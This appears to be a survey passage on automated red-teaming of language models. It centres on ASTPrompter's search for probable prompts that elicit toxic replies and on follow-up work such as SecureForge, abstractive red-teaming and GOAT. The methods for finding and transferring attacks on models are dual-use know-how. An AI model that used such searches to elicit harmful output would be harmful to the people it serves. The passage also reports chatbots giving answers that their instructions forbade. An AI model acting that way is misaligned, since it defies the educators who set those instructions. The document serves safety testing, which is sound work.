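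Hardy, Liu and colleagues also report that the attack transfers to Mistral-7B, Qwen-7B and TinyLlama, in both white-box settings (with access to the defender's internals) and black-box ones (without it). An attack can succeed against a new defender and still be unlikely under that defender's own probabilities. In the GPT-2 experiments, attacks that GPT-2 XL had learned against itself also had low perplexity for the smaller GPT-2. But a GPT-2 adversary that attacked GPT-2 XL did not get below the perplexity of an untrained one. Hardy, Liu and colleagues suspect that a small model cannot learn which text a much larger one assigns high probability. If so, a tester cannot save much money by using a small adversary to find likely attacks on a large model.

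### The trade-off between success and likelihood

In 2024 Hardy, Liu and colleagues found only a few combinations of toxicity and perplexity, and left the full trade-off to future work. In the published version, they trace it by changing γ. Each value gives a different adversary, and the adversaries' success rates and average perplexities form what they call an efficient frontier. Along the frontier, an adversary can succeed more often only by writing less probable text. Testers can choose a low γ if they care mostly about deliberate attacks, or a higher one if they care about what the model might do unprompted.

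*ASTPrompter*'s prompts were both likelier and more successful than AdvPrompter's. Pursuing success makes prompts less likely only when an adversary is already doing about as well as it can. AdvPrompter's prompts were improbable without being effective, so a better method could improve on both counts. The results on GPT-2 were similar, with the fine-tuned baseline having a higher perplexity than *ASTPrompter* and about a third of its success.

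The trade-off between likelihood and success is hard to avoid for a search that is already good. An adversary that can write anything can use both likely and unlikely attacks, so its best possible success rate is at least as high as that of one limited to likely attacks. Hardy, Liu and colleagues also expected toxic text to be less probable than other text in general, given what models are trained on. But the frontier they found is the limit of their own method, and a different search might find attacks that are better on both measures.

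Averages can also hide which prompts succeeded. *ASTPrompter*'s attacks on GPT-2 ranged from a log perplexity of 0.009, where almost every token was predictable, to 9.9, a perplexity of about 20,000. The 2024 tables give the mean perplexity of all the attacks and the mean toxicity of all the replies. An adversary could score well on both by mixing probable prompts that elicit no toxicity with improbable ones that do. Ruling that out would require the perplexity of the successful attacks alone.

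### Training on the attacks

In 2024 Hardy, Liu and colleagues wrote that they did not know how useful their attacks would be for making a model safer. They guessed that likely attacks would be more useful than the less likely, high-perplexity ones that other methods produce. They later trained a copy of GPT-2 on their attacks, and it became safer, but they did not train another copy on high-perplexity attacks for comparison, so the guess remains untested.

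Training GPT-2 to avoid almost any large set of toxic passages might make it less toxic, so testing whether likely prompts matter would require a comparison with a set built from unlikely ones. Hardy, Liu and colleagues could have produced that second set with their adversary without the likelihood term, which writes attacks with well over twice the perplexity. Those attacks also draw more toxic replies, so the researchers would first have had to match the two sets for toxicity.

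The GPT-2 test also fits the earlier version of their argument better than the later one. GPT-2 had finished pre-training years before, so the experiment is about repairing an existing model, and there is no experiment on safety work during pre-training.

### Judges, chatbots and GCG

All the experiments used automatic judges to identify failures. Hardy, Liu and colleagues warn that Detoxify scores text without information about who is speaking or why, and that it is biased towards profanity and poor at detecting hostility without it. An adversary trained on such a judge's scores will learn the judge's biases as well as the defender's weaknesses. Some of the swearing in the GPT-2 attacks may therefore reflect Detoxify's bias more than GPT-2's weaknesses.

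Failures are harder to judge with a larger defender. In one exchange with Llama-3.1 8B that Hardy, Liu and colleagues present as highly toxic, a farewell kiss leads to the narrator locking the other person in a room. This would be alarming in a conversation with a child but ordinary in a thriller. Llama Guard, the judge in the final version, covers more kinds of harm than Detoxify, but neither has information about what the text is for.

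All the defenders were base models, so the 39% doesn't estimate how often a chatbot trained to refuse would fail. Such a chatbot might handle most of these passages without failing, or it might fail on different ones.

Liu and colleagues never ran GCG, the method they contrast most sharply with their own. GCG's loss accepts any target text, so they could have started from the same Reddit posts and used it to search for strings that make a base Llama model write a particular hateful sentence. That would have given a success rate and a perplexity to compare with their own. Without that comparison, the evidence that GCG's attacks are improbable comes from other people's tests on chatbots, mainly those of Jain and colleagues. It is also unknown how much success a tester gives up by using likely prompts instead of GCG's strings.

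## Reception and later work

### Responses to the paper

Promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools for language models, lists *ASTPrompter* in its vulnerability database under the title *Low-Perplexity LLM Attack*. The company advises developers to add low-perplexity attacks to their training data and to red-team with them regularly. The entry has no severity rating and cites no independent reproduction of the results.

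Some of Promptfoo's claims go beyond what the paper showed. Its entry describes the prompts as statistically likely in normal conversation, but Hardy, Liu and colleagues measured only the probability that the defender model assigned to them. The entry also says the attacks evade standard safety filters, which the paper does not show for filters in general. Finally, it attributes the failures to models' difficulty in telling benign intent from malicious intent, but a base model is not trained to refuse requests, whatever the user's intent.

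Other researchers already wanted attacks to look natural. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) appeared two months before *ASTPrompter* and makes the same argument about perplexity filters. But some recent comparisons of red-teaming methods still omit likelihood. In *ToxiPrompt*, Lee and Lee (2026) compared their method with the 2024 method and three others. They scored the toxicity of the replies and the variety of the prompts, but did not measure perplexity or cite *ASTPrompter*. One of their measures of variety is the share of two-word sequences that are unique, which reached 94.6% for their method. Ordinary writing often repeats pairs such as "of the", so maximising this score may well push prompts away from typical text.

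Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, describe *ASTPrompter* as an earlier use of adaptive stress testing on language models. They point out that it needs access to token probabilities, and that Hardy, Liu and colleagues did not test it on models that make decisions. In one of their tests, a language model drives a simulated car on a highway. The model receives a description of the traffic and chooses whether to change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. An adversary can alter the prompt in nine ways, such as removing a type of sensor reading, adding noise or shuffling the details, which gives 240 combinations. The adversary searches for combinations that make the model's choices inconsistent or lead to a crash.

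Chakraborty and colleagues kept the search but left out the probabilities. Their reward treats the loss of any sensor as equally likely, though they note that a tester could add a penalty for rarer faults. They describe adaptive stress testing as a way to find worst-case conditions rather than the most probable failure. The adversary can only imitate sensor faults and reword the description, so the prompts stay realistic without a penalty for gibberish.

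### SecureForge

Liu has continued to test models with realistic prompts. In May 2026 he, Lisa Einstein, John Jang and colleagues at Stanford released SecureForge, which looks for harmless coding requests that lead a model to write insecure programs. They describe it as building on the insights of Hardy, Liu and colleagues.

For example, a developer might ask for a Python function that looks up a user by name in a database. A carelessly written function pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name may be able to read or delete other people's data. This weakness, SQL injection, is one of the top 25 in a catalogue kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. The developer meant no harm and may never notice the flaw.

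DeepLearning.AI, an education company, describes the procedure in *Custom Prompts for Safer Code*. GPT-5.4 writes coding requests based on each of the 25 weaknesses and removes any mention of a security problem. A coding model answers them, and a program called Semgrep checks the answers for known patterns of weakness without running the code. For each weakness, Liu, Einstein and colleagues kept 20 requests that had produced insecure code, 500 in total, and set half of them aside for evaluation. They expanded the other 250 into 80,000 by having GPT-5.4 repeatedly rewrite them as slightly different tasks.

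They then used these requests to improve the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. They gave GPT-5.4 Semgrep's reports on the insecure programs, had it suggest better instructions, and repeated the process until the results stopped improving.

SecureForge removes any mention of the weakness from its requests for code, which helps with the problem of blame that Koren and colleagues raised about pedestrians who walk into cars. If someone asks for vulnerable code and gets it, the fault lies with the request, but SecureForge's requests, unlike many of *ASTPrompter*'s attacks on GPT-2, are innocuous.

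### A different meaning of "likely"

The rewriting step uses Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a statistical method for collecting items in proportion to a score. Let *x* be the current request and *x′* a rewritten version. Let *f* be the share of the model's answers that contain a weakness, and *p* the probability that a user would send the request. To collect requests in proportion to both, the search would move from *x* to *x′* with probability

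$$A = \min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x')\,f(x')}{p(x)\,f(x)}\right)$$

Liu, Einstein and colleagues treat all fluent user prompts as equally likely, so the two values of *p* cancel and only the failure rates remain. If a request leads to insecure code 40% of the time and its rewrite does so 20% of the time, the search accepts the rewrite with probability one half. It always accepts a rewrite with a higher failure rate than the previous version.

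The formula also assumes that GPT-5.4 is as likely to turn *x* into *x′* as the reverse. In practice the model probably produces some kinds of request more often than others, so its biases still affect which ones end up in the collection.

The search in *ASTPrompter* could trade off a prompt's numerical likelihood against the severity of a failure. SecureForge distinguishes only between requests that read like something a user would write and those that don't, so a request for a login page counts the same as one for a tool that hardly anyone needs. It looks for fluent, benign prompts that are likely only in this weaker sense, and therefore cannot rank failures by how often they would occur.

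The change also has advantages. The search no longer rewards predictable text, so it isn't pushed towards the repetitive exchanges that GPT-2 XL produced. It also doesn't need token probabilities, so it works on commercial models accessible only by sending requests. That removes one of the limitations that Chakraborty and colleagues identified in *ASTPrompter*.

### Results on requests and on real users

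Liu, Einstein and colleagues told models to write secure code and listed the weaknesses to avoid. Over 250 benign requests, the models still produced detectable weaknesses 23% of the time on average. The requests came from a search for ones that lead to insecure code, so this figure is not an estimate for coding requests in general.

The improved system prompts reduced vulnerabilities by up to 48%, depending on the model. *Custom Prompts for Safer Code* gives these rates of insecure code among programs that also passed tests of whether they did their job:

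| Model | Told to write secure code | With SecureForge's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all models tested | 20.1% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.8% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 21.4% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.1% | 15.6% |

Semgrep supplied both the feedback for improving the prompts and the final score. Some of the gain could therefore come from code that avoids Semgrep's patterns without being safer. Results generally improved, except for code injection and missing authentication. All the tests used single requests for new Python code.

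Liu, Einstein and colleagues also studied 203 Python tasks from SWE-chat, a collection of developers' real sessions with coding agents. In 22 of them (11%), the changed files contained at least one new weakness. The tasks had not been selected for model failures, so they are better evidence about ordinary use than the 23%, and they provide the kind of evidence from users that the *ASTPrompter* experiments lacked. When the researchers turned the sessions into single requests and gave them to models with the improved system prompts, the code was again more secure, even though the prompts had not been optimised on any of these tasks.

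In another comparison, benign requests led to insecure code more often than requests written directly from the catalogue's descriptions of weaknesses. Liu, Einstein and colleagues suggest that safety training has made malicious requests less successful but done little about accidental harm. Naming a weakness may also remind the model to avoid it. In either case, a tester who used only the explicit requests would have underestimated the problem, which supports searching among benign ones.

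SecureForge changes a model's instructions, not its training, so it doesn't test the claim about negative examples. Liu has run the kind of pre-training experiments that such a test would need. In *Drop Dropout on Single Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) compared models of up to 1.4 billion parameters pre-trained with different amounts of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

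### Searching for categories of query

In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program, make a complaint much like that of Hardy, Liu and colleagues. They write that methods which optimise individual prompts find strings that real users are unlikely to send. Fixed lists of test questions, by contrast, are too short to catch rare failures. Rahn and colleagues therefore search for categories of query, each defined by a short description, such as queries in Chinese that ask about family roles.

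A model trained on public collections of real queries writes many queries that fit a category's description. The chatbot under test answers them, and another model rates how badly each answer violates a chosen principle, such as not being sexist. The category's score is the average of these ratings. A filter also measures how openly each query asks for bad behaviour, so that the search favours failures on queries that don't ask for it.

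Rahn and colleagues tried two search methods. The first uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories but leaves the query-writing model unchanged. This keeps the wording natural, because the query-writing model isn't rewarded for finding phrases that elicit bad answers. The second method keeps a pool of the queries that have led to the worst answers so far. A strong language model describes what these queries have in common, and the search then tests that description and looser versions of it.

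They tested seven chatbots, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1, against 12 principles based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In every setting they tried, both methods found worse categories than random sampling did with the same number of queries. In one example, questions about the future of technology were far more likely to get an answer about AI ruling humanity when they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. A student could easily send such a question, but a tester would be unlikely to think of that combination.

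Rahn and colleagues' examples show that ordinary text can cause failures even in chatbots trained to behave well, a question the *ASTPrompter* experiments had left open.

Their score measures how badly a chatbot behaves within a category, but not how many users send queries in it. Suppose a chatbot receives a billion queries. If one in ten million belongs to a certain category and the chatbot fails on 60% of those, it fails 60 times. If one in ten thousand belongs to another category and the chatbot fails on 5% of those, it fails 5,000 times. A search based on the average would rank the first category higher. A company could correct for this by counting how often each category appears in its own records, which would be much harder to do for a single prompt that may never recur word for word.

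The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has studied how to estimate the probability that a model produces a rare output, across all the inputs it might receive. In ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, small models produced the chosen outputs on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, too rarely to measure with the roughly 65,000 runs allowed. One of the more successful methods adapts GCG's search to find inputs that cause the output, then corrects for how improbable those inputs were, so this kind of search can also help measure how likely a failure is. However, the inputs were sequences of independently chosen tokens, which look very little like what users write.

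### Realistic attackers

A realistic test can also imitate people who are trying to cause a failure. In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (2024), researchers at Meta criticise most automated methods for not representing how people interact with AI models. Their own system, meant to imitate adversarial users, holds plain-language conversations over several turns, using seven known types of attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) differs most from *ASTPrompter* in emphasis, concluding that developers should judge defences by how well they withstand attackers who adapt to them.

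*Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) shows that ordinary users can also be adversarial. It examines more than 17,000 messages to chatbots, including chatbots that educators had set up and tested themselves. The educators' tests covered 91% of the intended kinds of use that later occurred, but only 26% of the adversarial kinds, such as users trying to get answers or have their work written for them. In 92% of the cases where a chatbot failed by giving the answer, its instructions already forbade this. A tester who looked only for benign prompts would have missed many of these failures, even though they arose in normal use. The study recommends basing tests on what earlier users did, which would let a tester estimate a prompt's likelihood from records of real use instead of a model's probabilities.
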